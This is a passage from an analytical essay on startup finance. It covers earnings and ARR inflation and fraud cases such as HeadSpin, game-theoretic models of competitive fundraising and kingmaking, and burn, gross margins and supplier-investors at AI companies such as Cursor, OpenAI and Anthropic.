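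This is evidence against Stein's argument, because if investors had fully corrected for the inflated profits, the two groups should have done about equally well afterwards. Some investors seem to have been fooled, although Teoh and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that managers inflated profits on purpose.

Their annual figures also mix months before the listing with months after it. In *When and Why do IPO Firms Manage Earnings?* (2017), Ertimur, Sletten and colleagues used quarterly accounts for listings between 1990 and 2013 and found no sign of inflated profits just before the listing. Unusually high accruals appeared about six months later, around the end of the lockup that stops early shareholders from selling. They were concentrated in companies where those shareholders were likely to sell heavily.

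The managers don't seem to have inflated profits to benefit their own trades. Accruals were higher when outside directors and large shareholders sold shares but the managers did not. The share price also reacted to inflated profits much as it did to ordinary ones, which again suggests that investors didn't detect the inflation.

An exit doesn't automatically end the incentive to inflate figures, since early shareholders can profit if they sell before the truth comes out. A tender offer, in which employees and early investors sell existing shares, would give shareholders in a private company the same opportunity. Nobody seems to have tested whether startups inflate their figures more just before one.

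### Reputation, checking and repeated dealing

Founders who want to raise money again have a reason to be honest, though the benefit seems rather small. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 41% of the companies with the most conservative accounting (170 of roughly 412) later sold more shares to the public, compared with 37% of those with the most aggressive accounting (152 companies). Investors' reputations may do more to discourage inflated figures. Ertimur and colleagues cite research by Wongsunwai in which companies backed by high-quality venture firms showed no unusual accruals after listing.

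A good reputation is also less useful to a founder whose company is about to run out of money. If the startup can't survive without the next round, a founder who reports an honest figure and fails to attract investors will lose the company despite keeping a good reputation.

Thorough checking appears to limit inflated figures. Ertimur and colleagues found that companies' accruals were unusually low in the financial year before listing, when lawyers, auditors and regulators were about to review their prospectuses. After listing, the inflation was concentrated in companies with few analysts and a low risk of lawsuits. A private startup has no published accounts for analysts to study, and an investor rushing to get into a popular round may not look closely. Investment bankers told Teoh and colleagues that even in public offerings they generally didn't verify audited accounts independently.

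Dealing with the same investors repeatedly does not always keep a founder honest. A founder who inflates this year's ARR has to explain next year why it didn't turn into revenue, but can cover the gap with a larger exaggeration as long as growth continues. The existing investors are best placed to notice, but they gain on paper if a new investor accepts the figure. Ertimur and colleagues point out that executives of newly listed companies have often founded several companies and expect to need the same backers again. That gives them a reason to help those backers sell at a good price, so a lasting relationship with one group of investors can make a founder less honest with the next.

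### Where exaggeration becomes fraud

American securities law covers private as well as public share sales. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibit false or misleading statements about important facts in connection with the sale of shares. An honest mistake isn't fraud, but a founder can commit fraud with a literally true statement by deliberately leaving out something that changes its meaning. Prosecutors don't have to show that any investor believed the figure, so a founder can't rely solely on the defense that everyone discounts ARR.

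HeadSpin, which sold tools for testing mobile apps, is the clearest case involving ARR. It raised more than $100 million between 2017 and 2020 and reached a valuation of about $1.1 billion. Its founder, Manish Lachwani, told investors that its ARR was over $33 million in 2018 and $54 million in 2019, though he knew the real figures were far lower. He admitted this in a plea agreement, according to *Silicon Valley Start-Up Founder Pleads Guilty To Securities Fraud For Overstating Revenue*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

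Lachwani had counted customers who had left and potential customers who hadn't agreed to pay, and he overstated how much real customers had agreed to pay. He also sent the accountant altered invoices, so the false numbers reached the company's financial statements. In April 2023 he pleaded guilty to two counts of wire fraud and one of securities fraud. A year later a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and a $1 million fine, according to the same office's *Silicon Valley Start-Up Founder Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*.

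HeadSpin's investors were professionals, but the checks that should have protected them failed because Lachwani controlled the records. The SEC says the fraud unravelled after the board investigated internally. It also says the company settled without a penalty because it had done so much to put things right.

The investors in Stein's model are never fooled because they know how much inflation to expect, but large-scale fraud is too rare for a general discount to protect them. Suppose one founder in a hundred invents half of the company's reported revenue. An investor who can't tell which one would discount every company's figure by 0.5%. That is correct on average, but whoever backs the dishonest founder still pays almost twice the proper price.

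Some practices that founders complained about in 2026, such as counting a customer who hasn't committed to pay, resemble Lachwani's. The legal difference depends mostly on what the founder knew and what information investors received. A company that announces contracted revenue as ARR but gives investors an accurate breakdown has probably not defrauded them. An angel investor or employee who buys shares relying only on the announcement might have a stronger fraud claim.

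False claims can also concern the technology. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases automatically, except in unusual cases. The Justice Department alleges that the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that he hid this from investors and most employees. The Information had reported in 2022 that Nate was using human workers instead (Fortune, 2025). The claims in the indictment are accusations, unlike the facts Lachwani admitted.

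Two other AI companies faced problems over their revenue figures in 2025. In January, prosecutors in San Francisco charged the founder of GameOn, a chatbot company, over an alleged fraud of about $60 million that involved inflated revenue. In May, the London app-building company Builder.ai collapsed after cutting its estimate of its 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million. So large a correction means the earlier figure was badly wrong, but it doesn't establish who knew that it was wrong.

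The heaviest recent sentence went to Joe Sanberg, co-founder of the online bank Aspiration, which wasn't an AI company. In June 2026, a judge gave him 14 years for defrauding lenders and investors of $248 million (Pettersson, 2026, *Co-founder of 'green' bank gets 14 years for defrauding lenders, investors*). The sentence wasn't for inflated revenue alone, since much of the case concerned forged statements that helped secure $200 million in loans.

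Sanberg had also secretly paid businesses and individuals to sign up for Aspiration's tree-planting services. If a company secretly gives a customer $100 and gets the same $100 back as revenue, it has sold nothing. Companies often pay to attract customers, though, and an open discount would have been legal.

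## Competition between founders to raise money

A founder with two years of cash may still decide to raise more when a rival announces a large round, because the announcement can influence customers and investors that both companies need. A business choosing software for the next five years wants a supplier that will still exist, and later investors may assume that the company with the most money will win.

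The effect on recruits is easy to put in numbers, as Cummings (2025), in *When Competitors Raise Large Rounds*, does. A startup with a $50 million valuation offers an engineer a 0.25% stake, which is worth $125,000 on paper. If a rival with an identical business has just raised at $200 million, its 0.25% is worth $500,000. (The engineer should be less impressed than that, because options usually cost more to exercise after a high-priced round.)

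### A game for two founders

In a hypothetical market, two competing startups are worth $100 million each. Each startup's founder owns 60% of it, a stake worth $60 million. Either founder can sell investors a fifth of the company for $20 million and spend the money on discounts and advertising to take customers from the other. The sale cuts that founder's stake to 48%.

If only one founder raises, that company wins three-quarters of the market. Its founder then has 48% of $150 million, or $72 million, and the other has 60% of $50 million, or $30 million. If both raise, their campaigns cancel out and each founder has 48% of $100 million. In millions of dollars, with the first founder's result given first:

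| | Second founder doesn't raise | Second founder raises |
|---|---|---|
| First founder doesn't raise | 60, 60 | 30, 72 |
| First founder raises | 72, 30 | 48, 48 |

Each founder does better by raising, whatever the other does. So both raise, and both end up $12 million worse off than if neither had. The new investors get shares worth what they paid and customers get the discounts, while the earlier shareholders bear the whole cost. The founders could promise each other not to raise, but either would gain by breaking the promise.

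Most of the damage comes from spending the money. If both founders raised $20 million and left it in the bank, each company would be worth $120 million and each founder would have $57.6 million. Cummings doubts that founders would be patient enough to do this. They tend to spend a round within 12 to 24 months because it feels better to be aggressive.

The $20 million could instead reserve scarce computing power that companies in other industries would otherwise have taken. If both startups get some, both can offer a much better product, and their combined value grows from $200 million to $300 million. Each founder then has 48% of $150 million, so the bottom-right result becomes 72, 72, while the rest of the table stays the same. Both founders still raise, but each is now $12 million better off than if neither had.

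In both games, an outsider would see two similar startups raise $20 million each within weeks. The games differ in whether the money increases the companies' combined value. In this example, that value has to grow by a quarter, to $250 million, for the founders to break even.

A race to raise money isn't worthwhile just because resources are scarce. If two startups bid for the same ten engineers, they raise the engineers' pay without increasing the number of engineers. The money does more good if it attracts people from other fields or pays a supplier to build more capacity.

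The pressure to raise also depends on how easily a company can use the money to win customers. In the first table, a founder who raises alone gains 25 percentage points of market share. If the gain were less than 10 points, neither founder would want to raise, even after the other had. Cummings points out that many markets have room for several successful companies, and advises founders not to react impulsively to a rival's funding round.

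### Uber and its rivals

Ride-hailing companies competed openly for investors. In 2014 Travis Kalanick, who ran Uber, told Vanity Fair that Uber had let investors considering its rival Lyft know that it would be raising money immediately afterwards, so they should think before committing. The venture capitalist Fred Wilson, whose firm had backed two other rivals, called the tactic unethical and said that such calls made him keener on the competitor.

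Primack (2014), in *Why Uber was right to ‘kneecap’ Lyft’s fundraising*, defended Kalanick. Uber had raised $1.2 billion five months earlier and reportedly wanted another $1 billion, and Primack argued that few investors could write cheques of that size. Founders also rarely want their investors to back a competitor, so a large investor that chose Lyft was probably lost to Uber. The warning doesn't seem to have hurt Lyft much, though. Its co-founder John Zimmer said the company set out to raise $150 million and raised $250 million, according to Business Insider's *LYFT COFOUNDER*.

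Kalanick later came under pressure from a competitor's fundraising. Carson reports in *Uber CEO criticizes 'irrational funding going on'* that Uber was losing over $1 billion a year in China, where its rival Didi Kuaidi had raised more than $3 billion. Kalanick said he would rather build than raise money, but that if he didn't raise it, "I'll get squeezed out by others buying market share". Lyft could have made the same complaint about Uber, which had raised more than $8 billion by then.

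His description fits the first table, in which each company spends to take customers from the other. But cheap rides may also have attracted people who had never used such a service, in which case some of the spending enlarged the market.

### First prize and second prize

Founders have more reason to race if the winner gets much more than the runner-up. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out the logic for employers who pay workers by rank, as when two managers compete for one promotion. Each contestant's result depends on effort and luck, and the better result wins the larger prize. Contestants keep adding effort until:

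cost of the last unit of effort = (first prize − second prize) × increase in the chance of winning

In a simple example, two startups compete in a market worth $200 million. Each extra unit of effort raises a startup's chance of coming first by one percentage point. The first unit costs $100,000, the second $200,000, and so on. If the winner gets $150 million and the loser $50 million, an extra unit of effort is worth $1 million, so each startup stops after ten units, having spent $5.5 million. If the winner gets the whole $200 million, each continues to twenty units and spends $21 million. Each startup's chance of winning is 50% in both cases.

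When luck matters more, effort changes the odds less, so the effect is weaker. If a unit of effort raised the chance of winning by only half a percentage point, both startups would put in half as much effort.

Contestants in this model choose only how hard to work, while a founder can also choose how much risk to take. Suppose a startup is sure to come second if it carries on as before, but its founder could bet everything on a new product, with a 20% chance of coming first and an 80% chance of ending with nothing. If first prize is $150 million and second prize is $50 million, the bet is worth $30 million on average, so the founder should settle for second place. If the prizes are $190 million and $10 million, the bet is worth $38 million on average, so the founder should take it.

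An employer can set the gap between prizes to draw out a useful amount of effort. For startups, nobody sets the gap. It depends on how strongly customers and investors favour the leader, and it may be far too large. This matters less if startups respond by working harder on their products, which benefits customers, than if they work harder on looking like the leader, which does little for anyone.

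### Offers before a founder asks

Investors also compete, sometimes by making a pre-emptive offer to invest before a company has started looking for money. This spares the fund a bidding contest and the founder weeks of meetings. But if the founder declines, the same fund may back a rival, and the founder would then end up with $30 million in the first table. An unsolicited offer can therefore lead two founders to compete for money when neither wanted to.

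Some venture firms borrow money so they can invest quickly. In *VC Firms Tap LP Pools, Warehouse Loans for Speedy AI Cash*, Hornstein reports that B Capital was eager to invest again in Reflection AI, which makes open-source models and set out to raise $2.5 billion in early 2026. Reflection's valuation had more than tripled since B Capital's last chance to buy at the old price, so the same percentage stake now cost over three times as much.

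In *Headcount Growth and Capital Raised*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz offers a benign explanation for such rounds as one of several hypotheses. Large rounds in fields like AI may be pre-emptive, with companies holding the money as an option to grow later. If so, these companies are more like the founders who left their $20 million in the bank.

Kingmaking goes further than a pre-emptive offer. A fund backs one young company so heavily that customers, recruits and other investors assume it will win, and their support then helps it win. Calhoun accepts in *Kingmaking Is How VCs Try to Buy Winners* that this can work when a business needs a lot of capital, or when customers prefer a well-funded supplier. Calhoun's best example is the data company Databricks, which asked the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz for $200,000 and got a $14 million Series A.

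Calhoun, an investor, thinks funds use the strategy far more often than those conditions hold. Money can't make customers want a product. The freight company Convoy and the scooter company Bird both raised enormous sums and still failed. But Databricks and Convoy are hand-picked cases, and Calhoun gives no data for the claim that most rounds above $100 million since 2018 have disappointed.

*Kingmaking* (Zava, 2026) offers a theory of why AI is especially prone to this competition. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars before there is a product to sell, and few funds are large enough to pay. In Zava's model, doubling the cost of a first training run removes about two-thirds of the possible backers. If 90 funds could afford a $250 million run, about 30 could afford one at $500 million and 10 at $1 billion. A small group of investors then chooses which companies compete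 before any customer has expressed a view.

Replacing many smaller funds with a few large ones need not lead to bad choices. The large funds may be more skilled, and little information is lost if the smaller funds all thought alike. Zava's model splits the winning price into a rational bid, a premium from funds under pressure to spend their money in time, and an error from underestimating the winner's curse.

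In the model, large early cheques also make it harder to stop failing projects. Suppose each research project needs $50 million, and spending the first $10 million reveals that 60% of them won't work. An investor who pays in stages loses $10 million on each of those failures. If the founders receive everything at the start and carry on regardless, the investor loses $50 million on each. The same number of projects fail, but later and at greater expense. Most of the labs that raised such sums in 2026 are too young to test this prediction.

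Some large funds' early investments look more like an attempt to hold a stake in every market than like kingmaking. Andreessen Horowitz took part in more than 300 seed and Series A deals between the start of 2024 and early November 2025, according to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook Midyear Update* (2026). That is too many for it to have expected every company to lead its market.

GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records thanks to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) explains why a firm as large as Andreessen Horowitz, which closed $15 billion in funds in 2026, makes small investments. A $10 million investment that returns 50 times the money brings in $500 million, only about 3% of that total. The larger benefit is the chance to invest far more in the few companies that do well. A founder can't assume that such a firm will invest again just because it invested once.

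### Do well-funded startups win more often?

The closest thing to a test of kingmaking uses seed valuations. In *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes*, Walker (2026) sorted 5,700 startups that raised seed rounds between 2016 and 2020 into four equal groups by valuation, then counted how many in each group later became unicorns.

| Seed valuation | Became unicorns |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.8% |
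| Second quarter | 1.5% |
| Third quarter | 2.6% |
| Highest quarter | 5.6% |

Startups with the highest seed valuations became unicorns seven times as often as those with the lowest, but they also needed less growth to reach $1 billion. A startup valued at $20 million at seed has to grow fiftyfold, while one valued at $4 million has to grow 250-fold. Walker found that about 6% of startups in every valuation group had at some point reached 50 times their seed valuation.

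So the expensive startups ended up larger but were no more likely to multiply their value, as one would expect if investors had paid a fair price for better prospects. The figures don't show whether the money helped these companies win or investors recognised companies that would have won anyway. Walker also warns that the figures use the highest later valuation, which is a paper value, and ignore exits.

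Carta's *Founders Don't Raise a Small Seed Round If Going to Series A* compares over 4,000 American software startups by the amount they raised. Those with seed rounds under $2 million were less likely to reach a Series A within two years, regardless of the year they raised. A larger round gives a company more time, so the money itself may help. But weaker companies also tend to raise less, which could explain some of the difference, and reaching a Series A doesn't necessarily mean a company has built a good business.

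An older study of 200 startup sales by Exitround, which matched startups with buyers, came to the opposite conclusion. Business Insider's *A Study Being Passed Around Silicon Valley* reported its finding that companies could sell for more if they had raised less. But Exitround included only sales below $100 million. A company that raised a lot and succeeded would usually have sold for more than that or gone public, so the heavily funded companies in the sample were mostly ones that had done poorly.

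Competition among funds seems to help some startups and hurt others. *Competition in the venture capital market and the success of startup companies* measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared market shares. Halving the index from its average of 0.08 is like going from 12 or 13 equal-sized funds to 25. The chance of a successful exit then rose by 2.8% for startups with less experienced backers and fell by 3.6% for those with the most experienced. If the effect also runs in reverse, concentration in 2026 should help the startups that leading funds choose and hurt the rest.

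### Early rounds in 2026

Seed funding has become much more concentrated. In the United States, rounds of $10 million or more took 51% of all seed funding in 2025, up from about a third in 2024, while the number of seed rounds under $5 million fell by about 20% (Khusaenov, 2026, *How AI Mega-Rounds Impact Seed Investing*). By late July 2026, 30 leading firms were taking part in deals worth 34% of the world's seed funding, compared with 11.7% in 2023. Other investors supplied some of the money in those deals, so the 30 firms' own share was smaller.

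Series A funding for American startups rose 60% to $42 billion, but about as many startups raised rounds as before, so the average round must have grown by more than half, to around $40 million. Most founders raised much less than that, since the median round in the first quarter was $19.6 million, according to GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026).

A few very large rounds explain only part of the $16 billion increase. River AI raised $1.1 billion in August, according to AlleyWatch's *The August 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026), and TypeSafe AI raised $870 million in October. Together, these two rounds account for about an eighth of the increase.

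Founders also have to show more revenue to raise a round at all. Roseanne Wincek told Chittum that $1 million of ARR used to be enough for a Series A, but that a founder now probably needs that much for "a decent seed". The competition resembles a tournament, with a fixed number of places, bigger prizes and a higher bar, which gives founders another reason to stretch their revenue figures. But $1 million of ARR may also take less work to reach than it once did, because AI has made companies cheaper to build, according to PitchBook's midyear update.

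It is odd that startups need so much more money if they are cheaper to build. Wincek says engineers and computing have become very expensive because so many companies want them. That explains why a single founder needs a larger round, but it is also consistent with wasteful competition. To the extent that startups outbid one another for the same people, the extra money raises pay without producing anything new.

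The cost of computing gives founders a better argument for raising early. Demand from data centres more than doubled the price of memory in a year, according to Gartner research cited by Chittum. A startup that bought a year earlier got more than twice as much memory for its money, though memory is only part of the cost of computing. PitchBook and NVCA's *Q1 2026 PitchBook NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) also argues that AI moves so quickly that companies with more cash have a real advantage.

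The huge first rounds for well-known researchers are the hardest to judge. TypeSafe's founders include a former OpenAI researcher, and Mirendil's founders previously worked at Google and Anthropic. Training large models is expensive, so labs that intend to do it probably need the money. But investors chose these labs before they had a product, so the size of a round may equally reflect a fund's wish to make one lab the presumed winner.

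Khusaenov, who runs an investment firm, would judge a large early round by what it pays for. Computing power, rare specialists and physical infrastructure can justify one. A startup that is still finding out whether customers will stay may need much less capital, and can sometimes fund that work from revenue or a grant.

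## Burn: what the raised money buys

A startup that raises $36 million may have enough money for three years or for six months, depending on its burn. Suppose it spends $5 million a month and collects $2 million a month from customers. Its gross burn is $5 million a month, and its net burn, which people usually mean by "burn", is $3 million. At that rate the money will last 12 months, which founders call the runway.

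Growth can lengthen the runway or shorten it, depending on the gross margin:

gross margin = (revenue − cost of delivering the product) ÷ revenue

An AI product's main delivery cost is usually inference, the computing that runs the model each time somebody uses it. If a customer pays $100 and costs $25 to serve, the gross margin is 75%, and the remaining $75 helps pay for staff and research. If serving that customer costs $123 instead, the margin is −23%, and each new customer makes the company use up its money faster. Successful software companies typically have gross margins above 70%, according to The Decoder.

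Burn can differ greatly from the loss in a company's accounts. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 but reported a loss of about $80 billion, because notes that convert into its shares had become more valuable.

### The burn multiple

In *David Sacks breaks down the Burn Multiple*, the investor of that name compares a company's spending with its growth:

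burn multiple = net burn ÷ net new ARR

A company that burns $50 million in a year and adds $25 million of ARR has a burn multiple of 2. Sacks calls a multiple under 1 amazing, 1 to 1.5 great, and 1.5 to 2 good, so this company only just counts as good.

If the company instead reports contracted ARR (CARR), and the CARR it added is 70% higher than the ARR it added, the increase is $42.5 million. The same spending then gives a burn multiple of about 1.2, which is great.

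The burn multiple can also make a company that sells below cost look efficient. Suppose a startup signs customers worth $10 million of ARR at the start of a quarter, and serving them costs $15 million a year. The full $10 million counts as new ARR immediately, but only $1.25 million of the loss on serving them falls in that quarter. If the rest of the business burns $8 million that quarter, the multiple is 0.93. The company will keep losing $5 million a year on these customers, who add no further ARR.

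### What easy money changes

Startups spend differently when money is hard to raise. In a survey Tunguz published in 2023, when down rounds were common, the average startup with a burn multiple of 5 planned to cut it to 1.5. Startups' burn multiples did not correlate with the growth they expected that year. Although these were only plans, they suggest that many companies had been spending money they didn't think they needed for growth.

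When money is easy to raise, a founder can charge customers less than it costs to serve them. Free credits, which give customers some usage at no charge, have much the same effect without changing the list price. A founder can also hire ahead of need, but some AI companies have grown very fast with few people, though their computing bills can still be large. Lovable, whose AI tool builds apps, went from 45 employees in July 2025 to 146 in March 2026 while its ARR rose from $100 million to more than $400 million, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth*.

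Long-term commitments to buy computing power are harder to reverse than discounts or hiring. Suppose a company expects $100 million of revenue. It can rent computing power as needed, at 60 cents per dollar of revenue, or commit to paying a flat $45 million.

| Revenue | Left after renting as needed | Left after committing |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $40 million | $55 million |
| $75 million | $30 million | $30 million |
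| $50 million | $20 million | $5 million |

The commitment is a good deal if sales go to plan, and it may be the only way to get scarce computing. But it turns a cost that would have fallen with revenue into a fixed one, so a company with disappointing sales needs another round sooner.

Anthropic has made very large commitments of this kind. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030. The spending through 2030 averages over $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, and much of it isn't under long-term contract. According to Peterson, Anthropic either couldn't cancel about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion or would have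 to pay whether or not it used the capacity.

### How a subsidy becomes a valuation

A hypothetical startup sells a coding assistant for $20 a month and spends $30 a month serving each customer. Investors value it at 20 times ARR, and it sells them a tenth of the company in each round. At this low price, it can quadruple its customers between rounds.

| Customers | ARR | Yearly loss on serving them | Headline valuation | Raised in the round |
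|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $24 million | $12 million | $480 million | $48 million |
| 400,000 | $96 million | $48 million | $1.92 billion | $192 million |
| 1.6 million | $384 million | $192 million | $7.68 billion | $768 million |

The low price attracts customers, which raises ARR and therefore the valuation. The next round then brings in enough to subsidise four times as many customers for a year. Staff and marketing would cost extra, but the startup can keep going without making money on any customer for as long as the number of customers keeps quadrupling and investors pay 20 times ARR.

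It gets into trouble when either one changes. If investors look at the gross margin of −50% and offer only 5 times ARR, the last valuation in the table falls to $1.92 billion. Selling a tenth of the company then raises $192 million, enough to serve the existing customers for a year but not to add any.

The startup would probably have to raise its price. Suppose it charges $40 a month and half its customers leave. The remaining 800,000 would bring in the same $384 million a year and cost $288 million to serve, leaving the startup with a gross margin of 25%. If seven-eighths leave, ARR drops to $96 million, and most of the growth came from customers who bought only because the price was two-thirds of the cost of serving them.

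The cost of serving a customer could also fall. If it fell from $30 a month to $15, the startup would have a gross margin of 25% without raising its price. Founders who sell below cost are often betting on this, and it's a reasonable bet in AI.

### Cursor and other coding tools

Au Yeung (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that annualised sales at Cursor, an AI code editor, grew from $100 million to $1 billion during 2025, while its valuation rose from $2.5 billion to $29.3 billion. Investors were paying 25 times sales at the start of the year and 29 times at the end.

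Cursor lost money serving customers for much of this time. Newcomer traced the largest losses to individual developers on subscriptions who used far more computing than they paid for. In June 2025 Cursor changed its pricing so that $20 bought a fixed amount of computing, enough for roughly 225 requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model, according to the careers site Simplify. At that rate, a developer who made 2,000 requests a month would use about $178 of computing. Some customers used up their allowance after a few prompts, and Cursor's chief executive apologised for communicating the change badly and offered refunds for surprise charges.

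Cursor was still losing money after the new pricing, with a gross margin of −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, according to The Information. Sacra estimates that Cursor's annualised revenue was $1.2 billion at the end of 2025. At that level, that margin means losing $276 million a year before paying any staff.

Growth alone couldn't fix this, because Cursor bought many of its models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sold competing coding tools. IDC (2026) explains that more usage meant larger bills from these expensive suppliers. Cursor therefore introduced its own model, Composer, and sent more work to cheaper outside models. By April 2026 it had a small gross profit. Sacra found that Cursor made money on large corporate accounts, which brought in about 60% of revenue, but still lost money on individual developers.

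Cursor had repeatedly struggled to raise money, according to Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) in the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Yet *SpaceX x Cursor* (Granda, 2026) describes how Cursor was reportedly raising $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation when SpaceX agreed in April to either buy it for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion for joint work. Granda expected SpaceX to provide Cursor with computing at or below cost if the purchase fell through.

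SpaceX later bought Cursor, so its shareholders now bear any losses on developers who pay too little. Peers reports in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that SpaceX burned $16 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $7.8 billion, though that includes rockets and satellites as well as AI.

Cursor's early investors did very well from its unprofitable growth, so the spending may have made sense for them. It is less clear that customers would have paid full price, since Cursor improved its margin partly by finding cheaper models. The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* describes a similar combination of fast growth and high cash burn at Cognition, which makes the coding assistant Devin.

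Gross margins are also hard to compare, because some startups record part of their inference spending as marketing. Suppose a company has $100 million of revenue and spends $70 million on inference for paying customers and $40 million on inference for free users. If it counts both as delivery costs, its gross margin is −10%. If it counts the spending on free users as marketing, the margin is 30%. The second method is defensible, since free users may become customers, but the company burns the same amount of cash either way.

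### Experiments that need plentiful money

Some burn pays for finding something out. In *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017), the economists Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf study financing risk, the danger that a startup with a good idea will fail because nobody funds its next round.

Suppose an experiment costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, the company needs another $50 million and will then be worth $200 million. When money is plentiful and the second round is certain to follow a success, the experiment is worth funding:

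10% × ($200m − $50m) − $5m = $10m

If there is only a 30% chance that somebody will provide the $50 million, it isn't:

10% × 30% × ($200m − $50m) − $5m = −$0.5m

The idea is just as good in the second case, but a sensible investor would turn it down. The investor could remove the financing risk by investing all $55 million at the start, but the founders might then carry on after a failed experiment, as in Zava's model. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that the most innovative projects benefit most from starting small and being free to stop, so some of them can get funding only when money is abundant.

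*Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013) found that startups first funded in busy markets were more likely to go bankrupt than those first funded in quiet ones. But among the startups that went public, those first funded in busy markets were worth more on the day they listed and had more patents, with more citations to those patents. A wave of failures after a boom is therefore weak evidence that investors wasted their money.

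Selling below cost can also be an experiment, if the startup eventually raises its price and sees which customers stay. The founder learns much less if the startup always closes its next round before that test.

*The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026) cites a PitchBook finding that reaching a $5 billion valuation takes 80% less time but 74% more capital than it used to. For example, a company that would once have needed ten years and $500 million would now need two years and $870 million. It would raise $435 million a year instead of $50 million, almost nine times as much, and have far less time to find out whether customers will stay.

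A company can reach $5 billion with much of that money still in the bank, so it may not all be burn. PitchBook analyst Emily Zheng told Garfinkle that AI is expensive to run and that higher valuations make a profitable exit harder.

### OpenAI's projected deficit

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts that Fortune (2026) describes. Research alone cost $19.18 billion, so OpenAI would have lost money even if serving customers had cost nothing.

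The cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, which implies a gross margin of 43%, up from 28% in 2024. The Decoder reports an "adjusted" gross margin of 33%, against a target of 46%. The two figures presumably differ because they include different computing costs in the cost of serving customers.

In a July 2026 presentation, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $278 billion between 2026 and the end of 2030, while annual revenue grew from roughly $36 billion to $350 billion. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that this burn forecast was lower than the $305 billion OpenAI projected in May. The July forecast is still far above the $115 billion through 2029 that Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025, even allowing for the extra year.

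Expected spending on computing and infrastructure rose from a target of about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, even as the burn forecast fell. The two totals may not cover quite the same things. According to Stan, burn fell because partners are financing much of the construction. If a partner pays for a data centre and rents it to OpenAI, OpenAI burns less cash now but commits to paying rent for many years.

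OpenAI's plan looks excellent by Sacks's standard. Burning $278 billion to raise yearly revenue from $13 billion to $350 billion gives a burn multiple of about 0.8 (using revenue in place of ARR). If revenue reached only $200 billion, the 2030 figure OpenAI had forecast a year earlier, the same burn would give a multiple of 1.5.

The burn probably wouldn't stay the same, however. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $840 billion over the five years, according to another article by Bao (鲍). If revenue were 10% lower and spending didn't change, the deficit would grow by $84 billion, or 30%. OpenAI could cut research or renegotiate contracts, but the more computing it has committed to, the less it can reduce spending. It has also lowered its prices considerably to win business customers from Anthropic and from cheaper open models.

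OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. At an average burn of $56 billion a year, that would last a little over two years, which fits Bao's report that the money could run out as early as 2028. OpenAI will therefore need investors again long before it can collect the revenue projected for 2030. When Peterson adds the $278 billion deficit to his valuation model, the yearly revenue OpenAI would need in ten years to justify its March valuation rises from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

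### Investors who are also suppliers

Some of the companies that fund AI startups also sell them computing. Suppose a cloud provider invests $100 million in a startup, which spends all of it on the provider's cloud. If that computing costs $40 million to supply, the provider has paid a net $40 million for a stake priced at $100 million. It breaks even if the stake is worth only $40 million, so it can afford to pay more than an investor with nothing to sell. The price it pays is therefore weaker evidence of what the startup is worth.

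This assumes the computing would otherwise have sat idle. If other customers were waiting to pay for it, the provider gave up $100 million of sales and has no such advantage. Computing was scarce in 2026, so the discount was probably smaller than the example suggests.

In the polemical *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that later investors start from the price a supplier set when it invested. An ordinary investor would also press a startup to spend less on computing, while a supplier earns money from that spending. Grogan concluded in March that the arrangement was collapsing, but by the third quarter Anthropic's revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Its suppliers' investments alone seem unlikely to have produced that growth.

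Anthropic's suppliers provide much of its funding. Its $65 billion round in May included $15 billion from large cloud companies, according to Peterson. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which gives Anthropic a direct financial reason to meet those targets. The Broadcom notes cover the rent on chips, and their 9% interest compounds instead of requiring cash payments. If the whole $42 billion were outstanding for five years, it would grow to about $65 billion, and none of that would show up as burn in the meantime.

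The best figures on how much money goes back to a supplier are for OpenAI and Microsoft. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, or roughly $6.1 billion, went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. This Week in Startups reports another $10.59 billion of research spending, bringing the total to $16.7 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue.

OpenAI's revenue covered 38% of its costs that year. If it covered the same share of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, $6.4 billion of them came from customers and up to $10.3 billion from investors. The investors' part may be smaller because some of OpenAI's costs don't use cash. Grogan puts Microsoft's total investment over several years at about $13 billion, so most of this money came from other investors, and Microsoft could report it as sales.

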